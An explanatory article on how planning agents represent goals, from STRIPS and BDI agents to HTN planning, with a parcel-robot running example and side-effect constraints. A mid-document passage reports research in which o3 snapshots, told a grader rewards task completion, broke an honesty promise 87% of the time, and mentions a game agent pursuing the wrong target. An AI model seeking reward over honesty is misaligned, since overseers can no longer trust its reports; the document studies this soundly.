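# Explicit goals in classical planners, belief-desire-intention agents and utility-based agents

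## What does it mean for a program to have an explicit goal?

An explicit goal is one that an agent's program stores as separate data and consults when it chooses what to do. The data may be a logical formula, a list of tasks, a record of the agent's commitments, or a function that assigns a number to each outcome. A person with access to the program can find the goal and change it without changing the rest of the code. Researchers have built agents this way since about 1970, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute described the planner STRIPS. The strongest agents of 2026 are neural networks trained on data, and nobody can find a line in them that holds the goal.

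An agent need not contain a goal. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, and they count a clock as a very simple agent. In their scheme, the goal may exist only outside the agent, as the standard by which people judge its design. Giving an agent an explicit goal is therefore an engineering choice to put that standard inside the agent.

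### A robot, a parcel and three rooms

*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) uses a service robot to teach planning. A similar example, adapted to a parcel robot, is enough to define the rest of the vocabulary. The robot works in a building with a hall and three rooms. The robot is in room 3, the parcel is in room 1, and somebody wants the parcel in room 2.

A *predicate* is a named property or relation that is either true or false, such as At(parcel, room1) or Empty(gripper). A *state* is one way the world could be. A classical planner represents it as the set of predicates that are true, and treats everything outside the set as false. The starting state is

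At(robot, room3), At(parcel, room1), Empty(gripper)

plus some permanent facts about which rooms open onto the hall. The parcel's weight is missing, and so are the people walking about. The designer decides what goes in, and the planner cannot take account of anything else.

An *action* changes the state. The planner works from a description of each action, called an operator, which lists its preconditions and its effects. Take(parcel, room1) requires that the robot and the parcel both be in room 1 and that the gripper be empty. Its effects delete At(parcel, room1) and Empty(gripper) and add Holding(parcel). In general, if $s$ is the current set of true predicates and $a$ is an action whose preconditions hold in it, the next state is

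$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{eff}^-(a)) \cup \mathrm{eff}^+(a)$$

which means: take out what the action makes false, then put in what it makes true. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, asked readers to keep the operator apart from the routine that goes with it. The routine turns the motors. The operator is only a description of what the routine should achieve, and the planner never handles anything else.

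A *goal* is a condition on states, here At(parcel, room2). Every state that contains this predicate satisfies the goal, wherever the robot ends up and whatever else happened on the way. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if applying $\gamma$ one action at a time leads from the starting state to a state that satisfies the goal. Five actions are enough here: go into the hall, drive to room 1, take the parcel, drive to room 2, put it down. A *policy* maps states to actions, so it covers many situations rather than the single sequence of them that a plan covers.

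A program can execute a plan without holding any goal. Nau's simplest procedure takes a plan and performs its actions in order. To test whether the plan worked, Nau has to add the goal as an extra input and a line that reports failure if the final state does not satisfy the goal. A more robust procedure uses the goal throughout. It observes the state and, as long as the goal is unsatisfied, makes a plan, performs the first action and observes again. If a colleague puts the parcel on the robot while it is still in the hall, the next pass yields a shorter plan.

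### The same errand in four forms

The errand can be written as the *goal formula* At(parcel, room2). Formulas are more precise than English, which is usually an advantage. Nilsson and Fikes translated "push a box to place b" as ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some box u is at b. If any box is already at b, the formula is true and the robot has nothing to do, even if the person who gave the order in English had a different box in mind.

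A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner stores the errand as a *task to decompose*, Deliver(parcel, room2). People supply methods that break tasks into smaller ones (fetch the parcel, drive to room 2, put it down), and the planner applies them until only executable actions remain. In *HDDL* (2019), a language for such problems, a compound task like Deliver refers to predefined ways of refining it and does not itself change the state. Suppose a colleague has already carried the parcel to room 2. The goal formula is already true, so the correct plan is empty. But the HTN planner still has to decompose the task, and unless someone wrote a method for this case, it will either have the robot pick the parcel up and put it down again or fail to find a plan. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, treats the two forms as aspects of a goal.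 The declarative aspect is the state sought, and the procedural aspect is the set of plans for reaching it.

The errand can also be stored as an *adopted intention*. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps the goals it has adopted separate from candidate goals. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, describe one such design, IRMA, whose four data structures are a plan library and explicit records of beliefs, desires and intentions. In the parcel robot, delivering the parcel and recharging the battery might both be desires, while only the delivery is an intention, stored with its plan and the current step. IRMA also filters new options, accepting those consistent with its current intentions. The intention record therefore shows what the agent is currently committed to, which a formula alone does not.

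The remaining form is a *utility function*, which maps each outcome to a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a delivery adds 100, each minute subtracts 1, and damage to the parcel subtracts 50. The short route takes 4 minutes with a 5% chance of damage, and the long route takes 8 minutes with none. The short route scores 100 − 4 − 2.5 = 93.5 and the long one 92, so the robot takes the short route. If the penalty for damage rises to 100, the short route drops to 91 and the robot takes the long one. Both routes achieve the goal At(parcel, room2), so that goal alone can't determine which to take. Russell and Norvig say that a plain goal is inadequate but a utility function still works when goals conflict, as speed and safety do here, and when the agent has several goals and can't achieve any of them with certainty.

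### Delivering parcels with no goal inside

A robot can also run on fixed rules. In room 3, it goes out to the hall. In the hall with an empty gripper, it enters the first door. Beside the parcel, it picks it up. In the hall with a full gripper, it enters the second door and puts the parcel down. This policy delivers the parcel as reliably as any planner, but nothing in it represents the parcel being in room 2. To have the parcel delivered to room 3 instead, someone has to work out which rules depend on the destination and rewrite them. Russell and Norvig make the same comparison with a taxi. A goal-based taxi changes its behaviour when it is given a new destination, whereas a taxi running on rules for when to turn needs a new set of rules. The two also differ in rain, when the goal-based taxi updates one piece of knowledge about its brakes and every behaviour that depends on braking adjusts.

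A machine can be designed to pursue a goal without containing a representation of it. Wooldridge and Jennings describe GAPPS, a program that takes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and compiles them into a digital circuit. GAPPS does all the symbolic work during compilation. The circuit pursues the goal in the sense that a person chose its wiring for that purpose, but it contains no expression of the goal that anyone could read or edit.

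An onlooker would probably say that all of these robots *want* to deliver the parcel. This description is often useful, but it reveals almost nothing about how the robots work inside. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. The description fits the switch's behaviour perfectly but adds nothing to what an electrician already knows. Similarly, Russell and Norvig hold that one can describe any rational agent as having a utility function, which is a claim about its pattern of choices and does not imply that the agent has an explicit utility function in its code.

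Reward functions cause the most confusion because they look like stored goals. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a function that returns, say, 1 when the parcel arrives in room 2 and 0 otherwise. The robot tries actions chosen by its neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. After training, the engineer usually installs the network in the robot without the reward function. Changing "room 2" to "room 3" in the function would have redirected the robot during training, but it no longer affects what the robot does.

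What the network has learned in the meantime is an open question. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, but that this does not make the agent pursue reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place holds the only red object, then training equally favours an agent that heads for red objects, one that heads for the place and one that seeks reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a real case, a well-known game-playing agent that learned to run to the right although its designers rewarded it for collecting a coin.

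Results from Højmark and colleagues complicate Turner's other conclusion, that trained agents probably won't pursue reward as their main aim. They took snapshots from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI language model, before any safety training. They then trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents about what the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards. On a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping a promise of honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. So something close to reward-seeking can grow during training, at least in language models, which Turner explicitly did not analyse. But even here the running model does not contain the reward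 function. Its behaviour changed with the beliefs about the grader that it had learned from the invented documents.

### Four questions about inspectability

*Inspectability* is how far a person can read an agent's goal, predict the agent's behaviour from it, and change that behaviour by editing it. It involves four questions, and an agent with an explicit goal can do well on some of them and badly on others.

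A person can read the goal At(parcel, room2) after a minute's instruction. A utility function with three terms takes some arithmetic to understand, as the two routes showed, and a reader may learn little from one with fifty terms even if every term is visible.

A program can store a goal that does not control its actions. For example, a robot could show At(parcel, room2) on its status screen while fixed rules drive its wheels. Reading the entry would not reveal this, but changing it to room 3 and seeing where the parcel goes would.

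An explicit goal is almost never all that drives a program's behaviour. The goal formula doesn't specify the robot's route, its speed, or whether the parcel stays dry. Those depend on the operators, the methods, how the planner chooses between equally good plans, and the motor routines that Nilsson and Fikes kept separate from the operators. A collision-avoidance reflex may override all of these.

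A program's symbols may not refer to what the reader thinks they do. To the program, "room2" is a label, which code for perception and navigation has to connect to an actual room. This link is called grounding. Nau's list of things that can go wrong includes a navigation error that sends the robot to the wrong room. If the robot puts the parcel down there without noticing the error, its memory will contain At(parcel, room2) even though the parcel is in another room. The general difficulty is turning the real world into an accurate and adequate symbolic description in time for the description to be useful. Wooldridge and Jennings call this the transduction problem, and in 1995 they judged it nowhere near solved.

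The same questions are harder to answer for learned systems, because people first have to infer what the goal is, if there is one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a small grid towards a goal square, and trained a separate classifier to locate that square from the model's internal activity. On the largest grids the classifier was off by less than two squares on average, so the goal's approximate location could be read from the activity. It was harder to show that this activity controlled the model's choices. When the researchers overwrote parts of it using altered grids in which the agent or the goal square had moved, the choices changed only if they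 did this at every layer at once and at particular positions in the text. The goal in the prompt was also not the only influence on behaviour. The model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, which Arghal and colleagues suggest may be because keys usually mean progress in games. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that several attributions of beliefs and goals predict the same behaviour, with no fact about which of them the system really has. With the parcel robot, there is at least a fact about what the program has stored.

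## How does a classical planner use its goal?

A classical planner uses its goal to decide when to stop and what to try next. It compares the goal with a state, and if part of the goal is not true in that state, it looks for an action that would make it true. STRIPS worked this way in 1970, and most later planners either copied its method or tried to fix it.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) defines a planning problem as a tuple $\langle P, O, I, G\rangle$, where $P$ is a finite set of facts, $O$ is a set of operators, $I$ is the initial state and $G$ is the goal. In STRIPS, an operator's effects consist of a delete list and an add list, which are $\mathrm{eff}^-$ and $\mathrm{eff}^+$ in the parcel robot's update rule. The planner removes the facts in the delete list from the state, then adds those in the add list.

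The two lists got the Stanford group past the *frame problem*, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier planner by their colleague Cordell Green described actions in pure logic. It needed an axiom to say that driving moves the robot and more axioms to say that driving doesn't move the boxes. After every drive, it might have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. Nilsson and Fikes replaced all this with the convention that whatever an operator's lists don't name stays the same. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) calls the convention arguably their key technical contribution, but also "vague and flawed", since years passed before anyone gave it a satisfactory formal meaning.

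### Working back from what is missing

STRIPS chose its actions by *means-ends analysis*, a method from an earlier program called GPS. The planner finds a difference between the current state and the goal, picks an operator whose add list would remove the difference, and treats that operator's preconditions as a new goal. It keeps these goals in a list, usually called a goal stack, with the newest in front and the original goal at the end.

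The parcel errand shows how the stack grows and shrinks. Here one operator, Drive(x, y), takes the robot from any room to any other through the hall, which keeps the trace short by reducing the plan from five actions to four.

| Step | Goal stack, newest first | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At(parcel, room2) | The goal is false. PutDown(parcel, room2) would add it, so the planner pushes that operator's preconditions. |
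| 2 | Holding(parcel) and At(robot, room2); then At(parcel, room2) | Both new conditions are false. The planner starts with Holding(parcel), which Take(parcel, room1) would add, and pushes the preconditions of Take. |
| 3 | At(robot, room1), At(parcel, room1) and Empty(gripper); then the rest | Only the robot's position is wrong. The planner applies Drive(room3, room1). |
| 4 | Unchanged | All three conditions are now true. The planner applies Take and removes them from the stack. |
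| 5 | Holding(parcel) and At(robot, room2); then At(parcel, room2) | Only the robot's position is wrong. The planner applies Drive(room1, room2). |
| 6 | Unchanged | Both conditions are true. The planner applies PutDown and removes them. |
| 7 | At(parcel, room2) | The goal is true, and the plan is complete. |

The robot hasn't moved yet: "applies" here means only that the planner updates its description of the state.

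At step 2, the planner could instead have started with At(robot, room2). It would then have planned to drive the robot to room 2 empty-handed, drive it to room 1 because Take requires it to be there, take the parcel and drive back. That plan has five actions and also delivers the parcel. In STRIPS the order depends on heuristics for ranking differences and operators, so a person who reads only the goal can't tell which plan the robot will carry out.

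### Subgoals that undo each other

A wasted drive is a mild example of a more general problem. The standard illustration is the Sussman anomaly, named after the MIT researcher Gerald Sussman. Block C sits on block A, and block B sits by itself on the table. The goal is On(A, B) and On(B, C), a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. The robot can move only one block at a time, and only if no other block is on top of it.

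If the planner starts with On(A, B), it moves C to the table and A onto B. To achieve On(B, C), it then has to move B, so it must take A off again, which undoes On(A, B). If it starts with On(B, C), it moves B onto C at once, but C is still on A, so it must take B off again to free A. A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next, without rechecking earlier ones, therefore ends in a state that doesn't satisfy the goal. A planner that rechecks the whole goal can recover, but it needs five moves if it starts with On(A, B).

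Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and third moves are for On(A, B) and the second is for On(B, C). The planner therefore has to interleave its work on the two goals.

STRIPS was prone to this because of how it picked operators. According to a footnote in Fikes and Nilsson's retrospective, the program matched goals against add lists and ignored delete lists at that point, so an operator chosen for what it adds could delete something the proof of the goal relied on. The puzzle itself is easy. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* describes a simple hill-climbing method that finds the shortest plan for a class of block problems that includes the anomaly, in time proportional to the cube of the problem's size. The difficulty came from assuming that a conjunction of goals can be achieved one goal at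 a time.

*Partial-order planners*, which dominated research in the following decades, dropped this assumption by leaving the order of actions open for as long as possible. Such a planner stores actions, ordering constraints and *causal links*. A causal link records that one action supplies a fact that another action, or the goal, needs. If a third action could delete the fact in between, the planner treats it as a threat and orders it before or after the link. In the block puzzle, moving A onto B would cover B, which must be clear to move, so B moves before A. C also has to move, and moving B onto C would cover it, so C moves before B. These two constraints give the three-move plan. A person can also read the causal links to see what each action is for.

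### From PDDL to planners that ignore deletes

Comparing planners requires a common input format, and PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, became the standard one. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIPS as a great influence on PDDL. A PDDL domain file holds the predicates and operators, which people (and lately language models) write once. A separate problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal, for example `(:goal (at parcel room2))`. To send the parcel to room 3, a person changes `room2` to `room3` in the goal and leaves the operators unchanged.

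Many of the planners that read these files search forward from the initial state and estimate how far each state they reach is from the goal. The best-known estimate comes from the *delete relaxation*, which Edelkamp and colleagues credit to Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel in 2001. The planner solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions add facts but never delete any, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate. Ignoring deletes had caused problems in STRIPS, but it works well for quick estimates as long as the planner applies the real operators when it builds the plan.

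After the parcel robot performs Drive(room3, room1), the relaxed problem needs three more actions (take, drive, put down), which is also the correct number for the real problem. After the pointless Drive(room3, room2), the relaxed problem again needs three, but the real one needs four. In the relaxed problem, the robot can drive to room 1 and take the parcel while also remaining in room 2, so it doesn't have to drive back. The estimate distinguishes the two moves only after the next step, when taking the parcel lowers it to two, while driving from room 2 to room 1 leaves it at three.

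Bylander's results explain why the guess takes little computation. When actions delete no facts, true facts only accumulate, so no plan needs more actions than there are facts. If preconditions also contain no negation, a program can find a plan in polynomial time. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-complete, so a planner that needs estimates for thousands of states usually uses a reasonably short plan instead.

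### How hard is planning?

The real problem includes deletes, and Bylander proved that deciding whether such a STRIPS problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Computer scientists assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, and is therefore simpler than Take(parcel, room1), which has three preconditions.

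Bylander's proof encodes the computation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape, as a planning problem. Three small operators represent each step of the machine, the initial state describes the input on the tape, and the goal is the single fact that the machine accepts. A planner that could solve every such problem quickly could therefore quickly solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial memory. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of states. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, so 50 facts give more than a thousand trillion. In general, the shortest plan is only guaranteed to have fewer than $2^n$ actions.

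In practice, this means that no planner can be fast on every problem, though one can still be fast on deliveries. Every block-stacking problem, for instance, can be solved easily by putting all the blocks on the table and building the towers from the bottom up. Only the shortest plan is hard to find. But a user has no general guarantee of a quick answer. If a planner has run for an hour without finding a plan, the goal may be impossible or the planner may need only another minute, and the goal formula doesn't help the user tell which. Bylander found the results discouraging for general-purpose planners and didn't think simpler languages would help, since restrictions severe enough to guarantee speed also exclude most interesting problems.

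Planning is hard to analyze even when each operator has just one precondition and one effect. When Edelkamp and colleagues studied this case, nobody had settled whether shortest plans can grow exponentially. They established that, across all problems with six facts, the longest shortest plan has 39 actions. The computation took about two weeks on one processor core.

### What a valid plan guarantees

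Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program can do it in a single pass, starting from the initial state. It confirms that each action's preconditions are true, updates the state, and tests the goal after the last action. If a faulty planner left out Take, the check would fail at PutDown, because its precondition Holding(parcel) would be false. Planning researchers have separate programs for checking plans, and the best known is VAL.

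Separating the checker from the planner makes plans easier to trust. A planner may contain thousands of lines of search code and a heuristic that nobody fully understands, but a bug in any of it can't make a correct checker accept an invalid plan. The bug can only slow the planner down or make it miss a plan. Few learned systems offer a comparable guarantee, because there is rarely a formal statement of the task to check their behaviour against.

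But the checker uses the same domain model as the planner. Suppose someone forgets to put At(parcel, room1) on the delete list of Take. In the model, the parcel is then in room 1 and in the gripper at the same time, and a plan to have it in room 1 and room 2 at once will pass the check. The check therefore guarantees only that the plan reaches the goal in the model. STRIPS models also assume that only the planned actions change anything, and that these actions are instantaneous and happen one at a time.

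Shakey, the wheeled robot for which the group built STRIPS, often ended up in a different state from the one its planner had predicted. Fikes and Nilsson therefore also describe using the goal during execution. For each point in the plan, a program worked backwards from the goal and the later preconditions to find the *kernel*, the facts that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each action, the program checked the goal, then the kernel just before the plan's final action, then the one before that, until it found one that was true.

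In the parcel plan, the kernel before the second drive is Holding(parcel) and At(robot, room1). If the gripper slips and the parcel falls in room 1, this kernel is false, but the one before Take is true, so the robot picks the parcel up again. If a colleague has carried the parcel to room 2, the goal is true and the robot stops. If the parcel is in room 3, no kernel is true, and the robot makes a new plan. The monitor sensibly ignores every other fact about the building, because predictions almost never match reality exactly. It also cannot detect when a sensor is wrong.

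### What the formula leaves out

A plan can pass every check and still not be what anyone wanted. In a harmless example from the 1970 STRIPS note, Nilsson and Fikes trace a problem in which object B must end up at place k and object C must not be at place c. The planner first adds a step that pushes C away from c, leaving the destination open. Because the robot must be at b to push B, the planner then sets C's destination to b, so that pushing C also brings the robot there. This plan satisfies the goal even if the person who set it wanted C in a particular corner, because the goal formula requires only that C not be at c.

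The same mechanism can do damage. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 have a connecting door with a vase standing in it, and the domain includes an operator for squeezing through, with Intact(vase) on its delete list. Squeezing through takes one action and going through the hall takes two, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will break the vase. Its model correctly predicts the breakage, but this doesn't affect which plan it chooses, because the goal test checks only whether At(parcel, room2) holds.

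Weld and Etzioni (1994) addressed this problem in terms of classical planning in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent deletes irreplaceable files to bring disk use below 90%. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of condition that a person could add to any goal.

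A *dont-disturb* condition must survive every step. If $W_0$ is the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) when, for every instance $C\theta$ of the condition and every $j$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where $\models$ means that the condition is true in that state. A *restore* condition is weaker. It applies only to the final state $W_n$, and it gives way if the goal $G$ itself requires the change:

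$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta$$

This puts the person's instructions in a strict order. Dont-disturb overrides the goal, and the goal overrides restore. With dont-disturb(Intact(vase)), the robot takes the detour through the hall, and it would refuse to deliver the parcel if there were no detour. With restore(Closed(door2)), it may open the door of room 2 but should close it afterwards.

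To enforce dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni adapted the threat detection of partial-order planners. Suppose every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner is about to add an action that deletes paper.tex. It has four possible repairs. It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file existed. It can *confront* the threat if the effect occurs only under some circumstance that the planner can prevent, but deletion is unconditional. It can *evade* the threat by adding an action that copies the file to tape, or *refuse* the action and look for another way to free space. Each check is quick, although the planner may have to search longer for a plan that meets the conditions.

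The planner is less reliable about tidiness. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring restore conditions, and then adds clean-up goals one by one, dropping any that it can't achieve. If the first plan makes a mess that can't be undone, the planner doesn't look for a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni expected this to matter little in kitchens and file systems, where most actions are reversible.

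They also considered a utility function but set it aside. It can express more than a goal, but the planner then has to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. The planning community later accepted some of this extra search. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition, partly because real problems often have goals that cannot all be met.

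PDDL3 has *trajectory constraints*, which apply to the whole course of a plan. An example on planning.wiki allows each lorry to visit each location at most once. A constraint of the form `(always (intact vase))` resembles dont-disturb, but if the vase is already broken, the PDDL3 problem has no solution, whereas dont-disturb has nothing left to protect and the robot can still make the delivery. Enforcing such constraints efficiently is still a research topic. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues describe a planner that learns during the search which states make a forbidden condition unavoidable. It often did better than methods that rewrite the constraint into the problem.

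PDDL3 also has *preferences*, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Another planning.wiki example gives a penalty of 10 for failing to visit London before Glasgow and 5 for not ending with the lorry at the depot. If a plan can satisfy only one of them, a planner that minimises the total penalty will satisfy the first and leave the lorry away from the depot. The goal has then become a small utility function, and someone has to set the penalties correctly.

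### Can the additions ever be complete?

Adding conditions one at a time protects only what somebody thought to add. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, compares this difficulty to the frame problem because an action can have many effects, and explicitly penalising all the bad ones is impractical. STRIPS dealt with the frame problem by assuming that facts stay the same unless an operator's lists name them. Perhaps a planner could avoid harm with a similar default, leaving everything as it was unless the goal requires a change.

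If dont-disturb covers every fact, the parcel robot can't leave room 3, because At(robot, room3) would become false. If restore covers every fact instead, the robot delivers the parcel and drives back to room 3, but it may still break the vase on the way, since the planner drops clean-up goals that it can't achieve. Minimising the number of changed facts doesn't help much either, because a broken vase and an open door count as one change each. Somebody has to decide that the robot's position may change but the vase must stay intact, and the original goal doesn't include that decision. Some side effects are also welcome, and *Be Considerate* (2021) quotes Dario Amodei and colleagues as saying that nobody needs to avoid one that everyone likes.

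More recent proposals replace the list of protected facts with something more general. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a negative side effect by its effect on other agents' ability to act, and has a cost-minimising planner keep such effects small. In one test problem, a truck must reach a factory and contaminates every cell it touches with oil, so animals can no longer go there. Nobody has to list which cells matter, but the model must include the animals and what they can do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) has an agent preserve its ability to carry out possible future tasks, and lists the choice of those tasks as an open question. These methods generalise better than a list of protected facts, and I expect them to catch harms that a list misses, but each still depends on somebody's choice of what to count.

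All of these methods can use only the facts that the model represents. If the model has no predicate for the vase, no condition can protect the vase, and a plan that breaks it still counts as valid. Classical planning research paid little attention to this problem while people wrote small models by hand and included only what the task needed. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that underspecified objectives may become an important issue for future symbolic planners. A model learned from data could have a far larger vocabulary, which would let a planner predict more of its side effects before acting, but the planner would still need to know which side effects people object to.

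## How can people control the way a goal is pursued?

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write down acceptable ways of doing a job rather than listing what a plan must leave alone. The planner may use only these methods, which *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) compares to the "standard operating procedures" of a workplace.

A task is *primitive* if the robot can perform it directly with a STRIPS-style operator, and *compound* if it must first be broken into subtasks. A *method* specifies the compound task it applies to, the preconditions that must hold in the current state, and the subtasks, with any constraints on their order.

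### Two methods for the parcel robot

In the methods below, the single letters are variables that the planner fills in, and Move takes the robot between two adjoining places.

| Method | Task | Preconditions | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-and-carry | Deliver(p, d) | At(p, s), Empty(gripper) | GoTo(s), Take(p, s), GoTo(d), PutDown(p, d) |
| Through-the-hall | GoTo(d) | At(robot, x), where x is a room other than d | Move(x, hall), Move(hall, d) |

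The robot is in room 3, the parcel is in room 1, and the task list contains Deliver(parcel, room2). Fetch-and-carry applies with s = room1, so the planner replaces Deliver with four subtasks. The first, GoTo(room1), is compound, and Through-the-hall turns it into Move(room3, hall) and Move(hall, room1). Both are primitive, so the planner checks their preconditions, updates its description of the state and adds them to the plan. It does the same with Take, breaks GoTo(room2) into two more moves through the hall, and finishes with PutDown. The task list is now empty and the plan has six actions. If a step had failed, the planner would have gone back and tried a different method.

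Suppose the connecting door between rooms 1 and 2 is open. Move(room1, room2) could then replace the two moves through the hall, giving a five-action plan that ends in the same state. A classical planner looking for the shortest plan would find it. The HTN planner never will, because neither method produces that move. Its plan will therefore not disturb a vase placed in the doorway, even if the model has no predicate for vases. A dont-disturb condition could not protect the vase in that case, because it can only be written with predicates the model has.

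The protection depends on how specific the methods are. A looser GoTo method, which let the robot move to any adjoining place and then try GoTo(d) again, would once more allow routes through the doorway. The safety of a vase in the hall depends on the motor routines, whichever method the planner uses.

The two methods also fail in what should be an easy case, when the robot starts in room 1, beside the parcel. GoTo(room1) has no applicable method because the robot is already there, so the planner reports that it has no plan. Someone has to write a third method that does nothing when the robot has already arrived, and a fourth for a robot that starts in the hall. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, count the need for a complete set of methods among the most stringent requirements of HTN planning.

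A method can leave some tasks unordered. In an example from Nau and colleagues, a method for transporting two packages doesn't order the deliveries, so the planner can interleave their steps. Each delivery begins by reserving a truck, which stops the other delivery from using the same one, and ends by sending the truck home. A goal formula about where the packages should be would not require that last trip.

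### From an apprentice's workbench to SHOP2

NOAH was the first well-known planner of this kind. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) introduced its central data structure, the procedural net, which represents a plan as a partial ordering of actions. NOAH was part of a project to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. As Tate (1976) describes it, the apprentice told the system whether he could do a step, and if he couldn't, the planner broke it into smaller ones. The hierarchy therefore gave him as much detail as he needed.

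NOAH never reconsidered its choices about ordering, so it could not solve some simple block-pushing problems. Its successor NONLIN, described in *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977), kept the alternatives. People described a domain in a language called Task Formalism. The recipe for decorating a house, for example, has six jobs, including pouring the basement floor and painting, and sorts their conditions by who is responsible for meeting them. The decorator must make sure the painting is finished before anyone varnishes the floors. The plumbing must also be in place, but someone else is responsible for it, so NONLIN may not add plumbing work to the plan on the decorator's behalf. Another type of condition determines whether a recipe can be used at all.

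NONLIN also recorded what each step was for. An entry in its *goal structure* might show that the scaffolding has to be up at step 6 and that step 4 puts it up. A causal link holds the same information. Tate expected this record to help the planner search and to help people monitor a plan during execution. NONLIN's successor, O-Plan, kept Task Formalism and handled time and resources more fully. Allen, Hendler and Tate reprinted the 1985 description of O-Plan in *Readings in Planning*.

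SHOP2 is simpler in that it plans actions in the order the robot will perform them, so it always has the complete current state. This makes it easy to do arithmetic in a precondition, or to call an outside program to find the shortest route. SHOP2 won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition. According to Nau and colleagues, planners with hand-written methods had quickly solved problems orders of magnitude more complicated than planners with only operators could typically solve. The comparison somewhat favors HTN planning, because whoever wrote the methods had already done part of the problem-solving.

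Hand-written knowledge can also be wrong. SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor, entered the 2000 competition with mistakes in two of its domain descriptions. It returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from both domains. For SHOP2, the team wrote a translator that took the operators directly from the competition's PDDL files, but people still had to supply the knowledge that made planning efficient.

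The best-known success of HTN planning is Bridge Baron, a program that plays bridge. In bridge, the declarer plays two hands against opponents whose cards are hidden, and there are far too many possible continuations to search. Bridge Baron used methods for standard tactics, such as the finesse, and considered only plays that fitted one of them. It won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge, as Smith, Nau and Throop recount in *Success in Spades* (1998). The methods were there to make the search small enough, not to prevent dangerous play. Reducing the search is probably the main reason people have used HTN planning in practice.

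### Planning with methods, and checking that a plan followed them

HTN planning does not guarantee a small search. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) found that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists.

The proof uses the fact that methods in an HTN planner rewrite tasks until only actions remain, much as rules in a grammar rewrite symbols until only words remain. It turns each of two context-free grammars into a compound task that produces one of the grammar's strings as a sequence of actions. The two tasks are left unordered so that their actions can interleave, and preconditions force each action from the first task to be followed immediately by the matching action from the second. A plan then exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, which is undecidable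 for context-free grammars.

A planner that systematically tries every decomposition will eventually find a plan if there is one. If there isn't, it may run forever, whereas a classical planner has only finitely many states to examine. This can happen when tasks can lead back to themselves (recursion) and the steps of different subtasks can be interleaved. If all the subtasks are in a fixed order, it is decidable whether a plan exists, though deciding may still take exponential time.

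In classical planning, checking a finished plan takes a single pass. An HTN plan must also follow from the methods. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that this requirement makes checking NP-complete, even when the sequence of actions is already known to be executable.

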